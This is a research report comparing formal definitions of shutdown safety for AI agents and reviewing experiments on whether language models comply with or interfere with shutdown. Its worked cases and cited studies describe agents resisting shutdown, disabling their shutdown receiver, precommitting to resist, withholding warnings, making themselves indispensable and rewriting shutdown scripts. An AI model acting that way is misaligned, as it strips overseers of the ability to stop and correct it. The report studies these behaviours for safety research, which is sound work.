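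Thorstad uses a gridworld in which an agent collects coins to illustrate how neutrality can worsen performance. A game normally lasts two timesteps, but pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect every coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only some of the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers, so there is no limit to how much worse it could do than the ordinary agent.

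This example uses a measure of neutrality from Cullen and colleagues, which is highest when an agent makes every length equally likely. Thornley's condition doesn't require that, and a neutral agent choosing between same-length lotteries may never act at random. But Thornley acknowledges that an agent that ignores its chance of continuing can still do badly for its user. In Thornley's example, an agent that values the user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It earns another $100 if it is still running at the next timestep, which has a 99 percent chance after honest work and a 1 percent chance after theft. Stealing earns $1 more at each length, so a neutral agent steals. The user gets $3 on average, compared with $100 from honest work.

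Thornley answers the charge of faulty reasoning by contrasting the agent with a person in an example from the philosopher James Joyce, where a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not your windshield gets smashed, you'd rather have kept the $10, but you should still pay because paying makes a smashed windshield less likely. That's true only because you'd rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. An agent with no preference between a short life and a long one lacks the corresponding preference, so by its own standards it makes no mistake when it ignores how its actions change the chance of shutdown.

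But this answer defends only the agent's reasoning. The user prefers $100 to $3 and may not care how long the agent runs. Thornley makes three further points about such recklessness. First, any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things that people dislike. Second, a neutral agent that does something bad will at least let people shut it down. They can then retrain it to value avoiding theft, which would make honest work the better option at both lengths. Third, developers would have to get neutrality right the first time but could have many attempts at everything else. These points are persuasive for a theft of $2 that the user notices and can undo, but much less so for an action that does irreversible damage before anyone can intervene.

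Thorstad also objects more broadly that the shutdown problem may be less serious than researchers suppose, in which case neutrality reduces performance and adds little safety. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely a capable agent would be to resist shutdown without neutrality, which the theorem about neutral agents doesn't address.

**Arranging shutdown in advance.** Neutrality can also require an agent to plan to resist shutdown. In a case Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an agent sees the result of a coin toss at the first timestep and makes $1 at each of the first two timesteps. If the coin lands heads, the agent runs for a third timestep but makes nothing more. If it lands tails, there is an 80 percent chance that people shut the agent down before the third timestep, and otherwise it makes another $3. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that would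 resist shutdown on tails, reducing the chance of shutdown in that case to 20 percent.

In a life of length 2, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. Among lives of length 3, more would follow tails with the robot, so average earnings rise from $2.50 to about $3.33. If the robot costs nothing, a neutral agent must build it. If it costs $1, a neutral agent won't build it, because building lowers earnings at both lengths, from $2 to $1 in the shorter life and from $2.50 to about $2.33 in the longer one. If it costs more than nothing but less than about 83 cents, building is worse in the shorter life and better in the longer one, so Neutrality doesn't determine the choice. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent prefers to build the robot at any price below about 42 cents.

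Thornley doesn't expect this to be a serious problem. The agent has to commit itself before the news arrives, because once it has seen the coin land, resisting is costly in the ordinary way, so it won't do it. Commitments take resources, and the least costly way to make one will probably be obvious to people, who can then turn the agent off. An agent that could commit itself secretly and with few resources would gain most by arranging to shut down after all but the very best news, which would be fairly harmless. Developers would still have to keep such commitments costly, since neutrality doesn't forbid them.

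### Accidents and tiny chances of continuing

A neutral robot should still look before it crosses the road, even though it won't give anything up to avoid shutdown. Thornley suggests a definition that allows this: shutdown means receiving a specific signal, so being hit by a car doesn't shorten a trajectory. Suppose a trash-collecting robot will receive the signal at the fifth timestep whatever it does. Crossing at once is equally likely to be worth 4 or nothing, which averages 2. Waiting for a gap in the traffic is worth 3, so the robot waits.

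Defining shutdown as a signal doesn't specify what the robot does once the signal arrives. If the robot kept running, its trajectory would have the same length as if it had stopped, so continuing wouldn't violate Neutrality. Neutrality therefore has to be combined with obedience to the signal, or with a signal that stops the robot directly.

Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance and doesn't ensure that an agent accepts correction, because it treats a very small chance of persisting through a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose that length instead means how long the agent actually runs, and that the agent has just received a shutdown command. It has time either to write a handover note, worth 1 whether or not it continues, or to begin a long project, worth 10 if it continues and 0 if it stops. Its chance of continuing is one in a million. An expected utility maximizer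 would write the note. But under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the note scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the project scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent begins the project.

The difficulty comes from Thornley's assumption, needed elsewhere, that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero. Even a length with a one-in-a-million chance therefore stays in the sum. Developers could give long lives much less weight, but the agent would then undervalue the future even when nobody had asked it to stop. They could instead train it to place no value on what it does after a shutdown command. That might work, but it is an extra requirement that comes close to obedience.

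### What a tester has to know about the agent

Neutrality needs no human utility function. A tester can check whether an agent is neutral without deciding whether paperclips are worth making or whether shutdown would harm anyone. It also doesn't assume that the agent has any particular internal design. Because preference is defined by choice, Neutrality amounts to a demand for consistency across choices, and a tester could check the paperclip agent in three steps:

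1. Fix the agent's length at 1 and offer it one paperclip or none.
2. Fix its length at 2 and offer it three paperclips or two.
3. Let its choice affect its length, and offer it the original options of allowing or resisting shutdown.

An agent that reliably takes the larger number in the first two steps but resists in the third isn't neutral. This test would work equally well on a utility maximizer, a language model or a lookup table, as long as each can be given the choices and understand them.

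However, the cost of resisting is a cost *to the agent*, so the tester has to find out what the agent values. A strict preference is fairly easy to find, since the tester can repeat a choice and see whether the agent always picks the same option. Weak preference is harder to check because it includes exact indifference, and an agent that chooses at random may be indifferent or have a gap in its preferences. To tell these apart, the tester has to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent now always chooses it. Strictly, an indifferent agent must do so for every possible improvement, and nobody can test them all.

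The agent's beliefs also matter, because the lotteries in the definition are the ones it thinks it faces, which may not match the tester's description. If the agent doubts that the tester has really fixed its length, its choices in the first two steps won't show what it prefers at each length. An agent that thinks disabling its switch costs nothing may disable it and still be neutral. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by using simple choices with obvious costs, which a competent agent should recognize. But these results support conclusions about a more complicated situation only if the agent understands that situation as well as the tester does.

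An agent can satisfy Neutrality without being useful or safe. An agent that chooses at random between all options has no preferences, so the conditions in Neutrality never apply to it, and it is neutral but useless. An agent that enjoys resisting shutdown for its own sake is more dangerous. It sees resisting as a benefit at every length, so it can be neutral and still resist at every opportunity. Thornley excludes such agents through the costliness condition, and regards this as the only real restriction on what a neutral agent may value. A developer who wanted to rely on the theorem would therefore need evidence about the agent's attitude to resistance as well as its neutrality.

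## Cases on which the definitions disagree

An agent can obey every request, never give up anything to avoid shutdown, and still leave its overseer worse off than if they had never switched it on. The table compares five policies, including one like this, under the definitions from the preceding sections. The cases are original to this report. In the first four, the agent wants only paperclips, and between lives of the same length it prefers the one with more paperclips.

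| What the agent does | Obedience | Shutdown instructability | No blocking or causing | Invariance | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a paperclip by not warning of bad runs | passes | fails (vigilance) | passes | passes | passes |
| Pays a paperclip to warn of bad runs | passes | passes | passes | passes if it would also warn when requests have no effect | fails |
| Disables its switch at no cost | fails | fails (obedience) | fails | passes if it would do the same when requests have no effect | passes |
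| Makes itself indispensable while making more paperclips | passes | fails (caution) | passes | passes | passes |
| Always shuts down at once | passes | passes | fails | passes | depends on its preferences |

"No blocking or causing" refers to the first two requirements of Benavoli and colleagues, under which the agent shuts down when told to and stays on otherwise. "Invariance" refers to the test that compares an agent's behavior when shutdown requests take effect with its behavior when they don't.

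### A warning that costs a paperclip

Suppose each run of an agent is either good for the overseer, with a utility of 1, or bad, with a utility of −3. The two are equally likely, and stopping a run early has a utility of 0. Early in each run, the overseer receives a log that shows which kind of run it is, but they read logs carelessly and react to the log of a bad run only one time in five.

Before a run starts, when nobody knows how it will turn out, the agent can set up a warning that will flash if the log is bad. The overseer always requests shutdown when the warning flashes, and the agent obeys every request. The agent gives up one paperclip to set up the warning.

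| | Stay silent | Set up the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 10% | 50% |
| Paperclips if shut down early | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of a full run | 90% | 50% |
| Paperclips in a full run | 5 | 4 |
| Overseer's expected utility | −0.7 | 0.5 |

If the agent stays silent, half of all runs are good, a tenth are bad and stopped, and four tenths are bad and continue. The overseer's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.7. With the warning, the overseer stops every bad run, so their expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

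Neutrality requires the agent to stay silent. Both options allow for early shutdown and for a full run, so they are same-length lotteries. Silence yields one more paperclip in each case, 2 instead of 1 with early shutdown and 5 instead of 4 with a full run. The warning's only other effect is to raise the chance of early shutdown, and a neutral agent won't give up a paperclip for that.

Vigilance requires the agent to give the warning. If the log is bad and the agent is silent, the overseer's expected utility is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 0 = −2.4, which is worse than shutdown. The overseer should then ask for shutdown but usually doesn't, so the silent agent hasn't ensured vigilance. An agent that warns does ensure vigilance. It is also obedient and cautious, since stopping it doesn't reduce the overseer's utility, so it is shutdown instructable. No policy can satisfy both definitions here.

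The log is accurate and the overseer could act on it, so the silent agent hasn't hidden anything. The warehouse agent discussed earlier deceived its overseer by leaving its mistakes out of its reports, and it still counted as shutdown instructable. Honesty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to ensure vigilance.

The silent agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown either. It would save the paperclip even if its choice had no effect on when it stopped, so under Ward and colleagues' test of intention, the lower chance of shutdown is a side effect. Thorstad distinguishes what an agent prefers outright from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. This agent is willing to stop when asked, but this willingness gives it no reason to help the overseer realize they should ask.

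The conflict arises because Neutrality treats preventing shutdown and causing it alike. Thornley wants agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown, since an agent that seeks it is unlikely to be useful. Barring agents from making sacrifices to influence shutdown in either direction serves that purpose, but it also bars them from making a sacrifice to tell someone that they ought to press the shutdown button. Thorstad's reason for allowing agents to encourage shutdown concerns catastrophes, but it also applies to this smaller case.

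The size of the harm also makes no difference under neutrality. If a bad run had a utility of −3,000, the agent would still save its paperclip. It would stay silent even if giving the warning meant losing only a thousandth of a paperclip, as long as it reliably preferred the larger amount.

The same reasoning applies to the log itself. If writing the log took resources that could have made paperclips, and the agent were free not to write it, Neutrality would require the agent to skip it. Without the log, the overseer would know nothing about a run, and the run's expected utility would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1. A vigilant overseer would then have to stop every run, including the good ones.

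Neutrality does rule out some bad behavior here. For example, the agent won't give up any paperclips to falsify the log, because that would be a sacrifice made to reduce the chance of shutdown. An agent that simply maximized expected paperclips would falsify the log if it had to give up fewer than 0.3 paperclips to do so. It makes three more paperclips in a full run than in one that stops early, and falsifying the log would raise the chance of a full run from 90 to 100 percent, for an expected gain of 0.3 paperclips.

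### What removes the conflict

**A warning that doesn't reduce output.** Suppose the agent makes the same number of paperclips at each length whether or not it sets up the warning. Neutrality then permits both options but doesn't require the warning, and an agent with no preference will choose at random. If it warns half the time, the overseer's expected utility is the average of −0.7 and 0.5, which is −0.1. That is still worse than never running the agent, and vigilance still fails. Developers would do better to give the agent a slight gain at every length for setting up the warning, because Neutrality would then require it.

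Warnings that use none of the agent's resources may also be rare. Thornley argues that seeking shutdown, like resisting it, nearly always uses resources that the agent could have put toward something it values. If so, giving a warning will nearly always use such resources too. Developers could avoid this by having a separate program read the logs and issue the warning, so that it didn't depend on the agent's choice.

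**An attentive overseer.** If the overseer reacts to every bad log, the silent agent ensures vigilance, and the expected utility is 0.5 even without a warning. The agent is now shutdown instructable, although its policy hasn't changed. If the overseer reacted to only two thirds of bad logs, the expected utility would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ⅓ × (−3) = 0, but vigilance would still fail because it requires a reaction every time.

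**An agent that values warning in lives of every length.** Suppose developers train the agent to value setting up the warning as much as two extra paperclips. In a short life, warning is then worth 1 + 2 = 3 and silence is worth 2. In a long life, warning is worth 4 + 2 = 6 and silence is worth 5. Warning is better in both, so Neutrality now requires it. If the agent valued warning only in a long life, silence would be better in a short life and warning better in a long one, so Neutrality would permit either.

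This is Thornley's remedy for the neutral agent that steals, applied to silence. It works less well here because it relies on people noticing the bad choice, and an overseer who misses four out of five bad logs may take a while to notice.

The new preference must also be for *accurate* warnings. An agent that liked giving warnings whether or not they were accurate might flag every log. The overseer would then stop every run and get a utility of 0 instead of 0.5. The agent would still count as shutdown instructable, because vigilance allows unnecessary requests.

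### Disabling the switch for free

Now suppose the agent has nothing to do while it waits for a delivery of wire. It can turn off the receiver for its shutdown signal with a single command, without making fewer paperclips at any length. The command has a slight chance of failing, so every length remains possible.

Obedience fails if the agent gives the command. Shutdown instructability also fails, because the system would almost certainly keep running under an imposed request, do(H = 0). Neutrality doesn't apply, because neither option is better for the agent at any length. A neutral agent may leave the receiver alone, turn it off, or choose at random. If it chose at random with the same probabilities whether or not requests took effect, it would also be invariant, so an agent could be both neutral and invariant and still turn off the receiver on some days.

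Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always takes resources from the agent's other work. This argument works for a busy agent, since Neutrality forbids resistance that takes even a tiny amount. It is weaker for an agent that can't use the resources for anything else, as during the wait for the wire. This case also differs from the one in which a paperclip factory covers the shutdown button by accident, because here the agent could leave the receiver alone without losing any output.

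Losing a thousandth of a paperclip would deter the agent from disabling the receiver, but the same loss would also deter it from giving the warning. A developer who relied on Neutrality would therefore want every way of disabling the switch to leave the agent worse off, and every way of alerting the overseer to leave it no worse off or slightly better off, rather than penalizing all influence on shutdown.

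### Making itself indispensable

An agent running a metalworks replaces the manual furnace controls with its own software. This increases paperclip production however long the agent runs. The agent also neglects maintenance, so leaving it on has a utility of −1 for the overseer. Shutting it down would leave the furnaces with no controls, which has a utility of −6.

Like the hospital agent, this agent is obedient and ensures vigilance but isn't cautious. It would replace the controls whether or not requests took effect, so it is invariant. Neutrality *requires* it to replace them, because this yields more paperclips at every length.

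The result changes if the agent removes the controls for a different reason. Suppose its software were no better than the manual controls, and it gave up a paperclip to remove them only so that people would hesitate to turn it off. Neutrality would forbid that trade. The invariance test would also detect it, because the agent would have no reason to remove the controls if requests had no effect. Caution fails in both versions because it depends on what shutdown would do to the overseer, not on why the agent made shutdown harmful.

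Gunter and colleagues note that their notion of safety, which requires only that an agent eventually shut down, doesn't include obedience or vigilance. They add that it can include something like caution, if the modeler counts a state as safe only when the agent has shut down harmlessly. The metalworks agent would then have no safe state to enter after replacing the controls, unless someone first reinstalled the old ones. The modeler still has to judge what counts as harm, but does so when defining a safe state rather than a safe agent.

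### Always shutting down at once

An agent that shuts down as soon as anyone starts it, before it has affected anything, is obedient. It ensures vigilance because its overseer never has a reason to ask for shutdown. If shutdown at the start gives the overseer a utility of 0, the neutral level, the agent is cautious too and so meets all three conditions of shutdown instructability. It also passes the invariance test, since it behaves the same way whether or not requests would take effect.

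Gunter and colleagues describe one way to get an agent that seeks shutdown. If shutdown has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward, an agent that maximizes reward will shut down as soon as it can. They call these agents fairly safe but not very useful. They suggest that such an agent could serve as a starting point, since their results concern whether an agent known to be safe in one setting remains safe in a similar one.

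Benavoli and colleagues' requirements exclude this agent, because it causes its own shutdown when the overseer wants it on. It passes Neutrality if it has no preferences between lives of the same length, because the conditions in Neutrality then never apply. The agent with negative rewards fails Neutrality, because it would accept a loss now to make a short life more likely. For example, it would accept a loss of 5 now to avoid losing 1 at each of the next hundred timesteps.

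An agent can therefore be neutral in Thornley's sense while getting the lowest possible score on the measure of neutrality that Cullen and colleagues use. That measure, as Thorstad sets it out, is

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that makes them equally likely scores 1, and one that always shuts down at once scores 0.

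### Which definitions imply which

Under Carey and Everitt's definitions, full shutdown instructability implies the weak form, which implies shutdown alignment. An agent that is both shutdown-aligned and cautious is beneficial.

The chain doesn't generally run backwards, but Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown aligned agent is weakly shutdown instructable under four conditions:

1. It doesn't always shut down.
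2. Its own decision determines whether the system stops.
3. It is uncertain about the overseer's values. If the overseer asks for shutdown or isn't vigilant, then for all the agent knows, shutdown might be better.
4. It is cautious.

The chatbot that manipulates its users and inverts their requests escapes this theorem because it isn't uncertain about what they want.

An agent can meet any two of obedience, vigilance and caution and fail the third. The silent agent is obedient and cautious but doesn't ensure vigilance. The metalworks agent is obedient and ensures vigilance but isn't cautious. An agent that turns off its receiver and then does only good work that the overseer could do without ensures vigilance and is cautious but isn't obedient. The overseer never needs to stop it, and stopping it would do no harm, but it would ignore a shutdown request.

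Neutrality is independent of both shutdown instructability and obedience. The silent agent is neutral but not shutdown instructable, although with an attentive overseer it is both. The agent that gives something up for the warning is shutdown instructable and obedient but not neutral. An agent that gives something up to disable its switch is neither neutral nor shutdown instructable. An agent that disables its switch without giving anything up can be neutral but not obedient.

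Invariance and obedience are also independent. An agent can be invariant while ignoring every request, as in the gridworld example. An agent can also be fully obedient but fail the invariance test, for example if it warns its overseer only when the overseer can stop it. That failure seems harmless, even sensible, since the warning may be pointless if nobody can act on it.

Invariance and Neutrality are more closely related. Under Neutrality+, Thornley's stronger condition, an agent compares options by adding up their value at each length, ignoring how probable each length is. Suppose that making requests ineffective changes these probabilities but leaves every length possible and doesn't change what the agent would achieve at each one. The sums then stay the same, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ will have the same preferences in both environments. It could fail the invariance test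 only by choosing differently between options with equal sums.

This implication fails if the agent learns something from surviving. The agent in the earlier example treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power, but surviving would not be such evidence if requests had no effect anyway. The agent would then expect different things at each length in the two environments, so its choices might differ too. Invariance does not imply neutrality, since an agent that always pays for the warning is invariant but not neutral.

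### What each result depends on

Replacing the careless overseer with an attentive one changes whether the silent agent is shutdown instructable, but not whether it is obedient, invariant or neutral. Vigilance depends on the overseer's attention and information as well as their values, while caution depends only on their values. Shutting down the same agent might do no harm if the metalworks' owner planned to scrap the furnaces and didn't mind losing them.

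Obedience does not depend on the overseer's habits or the agent's preferences. Two agents that would always shut down are equally obedient, even if one does so because it enjoys pleasing people and the other does so out of indifference. The two-environment test is similar. Benavoli and colleagues' first two requirements depend on what the overseer actually says, but not on whether the overseer is right to say it.

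Neutrality depends on an agent's preferences, so an observer can't always tell from a single choice whether the agent is neutral. Of two agents that give up a paperclip to warn people, one may care only about paperclips, while the other may value warning people. Both make this trade when a bad run is possible, but only the second is neutral. The earlier test with fixed lengths would tell them apart, because only the second would still give up a paperclip to warn people.

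## What tests of current AI agents measure

Published experiments cover only some of these definitions. Researchers have tested whether agents stop when told to, whether they interfere with a shutdown they know is coming, and whether they give something up to change the time of shutdown. Hudson's experiments are relevant to invariance. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of vigilance or caution.

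### Stopping when told to

ShutdownMod, which Biyani and colleagues published in October 2026, is the closest test of obedience. It inserts shutdown requests into records of agents at work, which is close to the intervention do(H = 0).

They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains jobs that an agent does by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in each task, which makes 3,000 planned tests per model and source, and 63,000 in all. The requests were a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that needed the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted token budget. (The paper's main text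 shortens the cancellation notice, which in full also told the agent to terminate.)

The table gives the percentage of responses that were non-compliant, meaning that the model deferred the shutdown, rejected it or issued more commands for its task.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
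| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Every model failed to comply at least once, so none is obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense. The definition doesn't distinguish GPT-5.6-Sol from Qwen, although Qwen's noncompliance rate on Terminal-Bench was about 35 times higher. The rates are therefore more useful than the definition for comparing models.

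A single rate can also hide differences by type of request and by timing. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27 percent of the production-incident requests but only 2 percent of the cancellations. On SWE-chat, its failure rate was highest for the plain instruction to stop, at 18 percent. The effect of timing was inconsistent. Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 22 percent in the first tenth of the recorded work to 3 percent in the last, while DeepSeek's on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 percent.

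The table also leaves out replies that contained neither a registered decision nor any task commands, such as empty or malformed ones. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, but it registered a stop in only 93.9 percent of tests. DeepSeek did so in 71.5 percent. These missing stops matter because obedience concerns whether the system shuts down. Whether the system would keep running after such a reply depends on the program around the model, which could treat a missing decision as a stop.

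The scores may make other replies look worse than they were. Of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose stated reasons the researchers classified, 18.5 percent accepted the shutdown in words and did not ask for more time, but used the command for deferring it. Among responses to the plain instruction to stop, the share was 46 percent. These models may have misunderstood the commands, but a controller that followed the one they used would have left them running.

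On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of non-compliant responses came after a signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine, compared with 25.1 percent on SWE-bench and 11.4 percent on Terminal-Bench. So doubt about who sent the request can't explain all of the refusals. The reason agents gave most often on SWE-chat was that the task took priority.

Agents had confirmed the signature in 60.8 percent of the SWE-chat tests in which they failed to comply, but they had confirmed it in 73.6 percent of all SWE-chat tests, so the first figure doesn't show that verification made refusal more likely. The published rates imply that agents failed to comply in about 1.1 percent of the tests in which they had confirmed the signature and 2.0 percent of those in which they hadn't. For Qwen on Terminal-Bench, the gap was much larger, at 1.8 percent against 28.7 percent. But the agents chose whether to check,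 so these differences may arise because agents already inclined to comply checked more often.

### When the agent can't check who is asking

Biyani and colleagues also ran 300 tests per model on each of the two benchmarks without a trusted operator or a signature. They report large increases in non-compliance, with Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rising from 11.7 to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's from 0 to 23.0 percent.

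Part of this increase comes from a difference in scoring. In the runs without a signature, a reply that registered no decision counted as non-compliant, but in the main runs it counted only if it contained further work on the task. The next table compares how often each model failed to register a stop on Terminal-Bench, a measure that treats such replies the same way in both sets of runs. The last column shows how many of the 32 planted halt orders made each model stop.

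| Model | No stop, with signature check | No stop, without it | Stopped by planted orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |

Six of the seven models still stopped less often without the check, but DeepSeek stopped far more often, perhaps because it had trouble with the format of the verification procedure. The two sets of runs differ in several ways, including the reminder that the request could be verified, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signature.

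The wording mattered even more here. Without the check, Fable 5 failed to stop after 70 percent of the token-budget warnings on Terminal-Bench, but only 4 percent of the emergency halts from a human overseer. An agent might reasonably read a token-budget warning as advice about resources, as Kimi did in one reply from the main runs, where it took the warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

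A model that rarely refuses genuine requests to stop may also obey planted ones. GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek obeyed genuine unsigned requests most reliably, but planted orders stopped them 12, 26 and 5 times out of 32, respectively. Qwen ignored every planted order, but it also ignored or refused nearly half of the genuine requests. Obedience measures count only failures to follow genuine requests, so a developer also has to measure how often planted orders stop the model.

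### Interfering with shutdown

A model can also act to prevent a shutdown from taking effect. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested this in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), best known for its results on leading 2025 models. As Thorstad describes the experiment, thirteen models had to solve a series of math problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

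OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when also told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and in 2 percent when told that shutdown should take priority over every other instruction.

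The first condition doesn't cleanly test obedience, because the models were told to finish the problems and warned that shutdown was coming, but were not asked to allow it. Resistance is much better evidence of disobedience when the instructions include that request, and in that condition most of the resistance came from Grok 4.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda applied a stricter measure to the same kind of situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as complying only if its next action was to run the command that would shut it down. Saving its answers first counted as a failure, even if it then ran the command.

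| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Instructions only to complete the problems | 7% |
| Added instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear priority for shutdown, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 trials. With the clarified instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the instructions did not make clear to the models which one took priority, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. They don't claim that their wording would work in other settings. Some resistance remained when they tried the clarified prompts from Schlatter and colleagues.

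A reader of the post objected that models may still reason that avoiding shutdown would serve their goals, and merely give more weight to explicit instructions for now. If so, clear instructions suppress resistance in this situation without removing the reasoning that could produce it in others. The experiment can't settle this, because models should resist less when shutdown clearly has priority, and not at all after the task is done, whether the cause is ambiguity or a concern for finishing the task.

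Under a behavioral definition, an agent that keeps working because it has misunderstood its priorities is as disobedient as one that wants to survive. The dispute over which explanation is right therefore matters for predicting what models will do, but much less for classifying what they did. Sensitivity to wording does matter under this definition, because an agent might avoid shutdown if the user forgets to mention that shutdown takes priority.

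These experiments don't establish whether the models were neutral either. A longer run let them answer more problems, so they may have resisted shutdown to extend the run. To show that a model violated Neutrality, a tester would also have to show that resisting left it worse off at each possible run length.

Interference continued after the 2025 models. In November 2026 the Beijing organization Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned and paid for. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model interfered with its shutdown in 40 percent of the relevant scripted tests without added guardrails. ShutdownMod found much lower rates of non-compliance for the same model, between 1.7 and 8.5 percent, but the two results needn't conflict. In ShutdownMod, the researchers blocked commands and judged the model's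 reply to a request, so the model had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with.

### Giving something up to influence shutdown

Neutrality requires a different kind of test, in which an agent must give something up to influence shutdown. Cullen and colleagues worked toward such a test by training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Their first agents were small neural networks that collected coins in gridworlds with a button that delayed shutdown, like the one in Thorstad's example.

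The training method makes a length pay less each time the agent repeats it. An agent goes through a series of runs in gridworlds that look identical, and the reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. Dividing by m keeps a long run from earning more reward merely because it contains more coins. The current run's number in the series is i, the number of available lengths is k, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and was 0.9 in the gridworlds.

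Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. In the third run, (i − 1)/k = 1. If the agent collects everything available, another short run gives a reward of 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, and a long run gives 0.9^(0 − 1), or about 1.11. An agent that remembered its earlier runs could alternate between lengths, but these agents had no such memory, so they did best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as possible within it.

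The test used 200 gridworlds built from designs that the agents hadn't seen in training. Agents trained this way scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm, on the entropy measure from the previous section, which has a maximum of 1. Ordinary agents scored 0, and an agent that chose one length 80 percent of the time would score 0.72. The trained agents also collected 74 percent of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 67 and 64 percent for the two kinds of ordinary agent. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helped prevent the agents from adapting too closely to the training gridworlds.

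Results were similar for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which chose between written descriptions of runs. In 1,000 test choices, it picked the best short run 564 times, the best long run 436 times, and never a worse run of either length.

A high entropy score doesn't show that an agent is neutral in Thornley's sense. The paperclip agent described earlier has a 90 percent chance of a short life if it allows shutdown and a 10 percent chance if it gives up a paperclip to resist. If it chose between these options by tossing a fair coin, its chance of a short life would be 50 percent (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%). It would get a perfect score of 1, even though it gave up a paperclip to resist half the time. A neutral agent would always allow shutdown and score only 0.47.

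The entropy measure works as a training target when each option fixes how long the agent will run before shutdown. When every option leaves several lengths possible, the agent should not choose randomly if one option is better at each length. Cullen and colleagues' training therefore depends on Thornley's argument that choosing randomly between known lengths leads agents to avoid options that are worse at each length when the length is uncertain.

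An early test gave some support to this argument. On 100 prompts, a language model could influence its human overseer, which would increase its expected reward but lower its reward at each length. The model influenced the overseer 91 percent of the time with ordinary training and 47 percent of the time with the new training.

The team then ran a larger version with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on choices between lives of known length, both models scored above 0.99 on the entropy measure. The researchers also gave them 500 prompts of a kind they hadn't trained on, each offering a choice between leaving the chances of shutdown alone and making longer lives more likely. Influencing shutdown raised the model's expected score but lowered its score at every possible length of life, as in the paperclip case, so a neutral agent would never do it.

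| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first row shows that the training roughly halved the behavior, but a neutral agent's probability would be close to zero. The second row looks much better because it records only which option was most likely, not how close each choice was. On these prompts, Qwen would almost never influence shutdown if developers always had it take its most likely option, but it would do so about three times in ten if they had it choose according to its probabilities. How close the trained model comes to neutrality therefore depends on how developers run it.

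Control tests help to separate neutrality from a dislike of influencing shutdown. When influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, Neutrality required the model to do it. The trained Qwen model favored doing so, but the trained Llama model was reluctant. The Llama model's lower probability of influencing shutdown in the main test may therefore partly reflect a general aversion to that kind of option rather than neutrality, though such an aversion might be welcome in practice.

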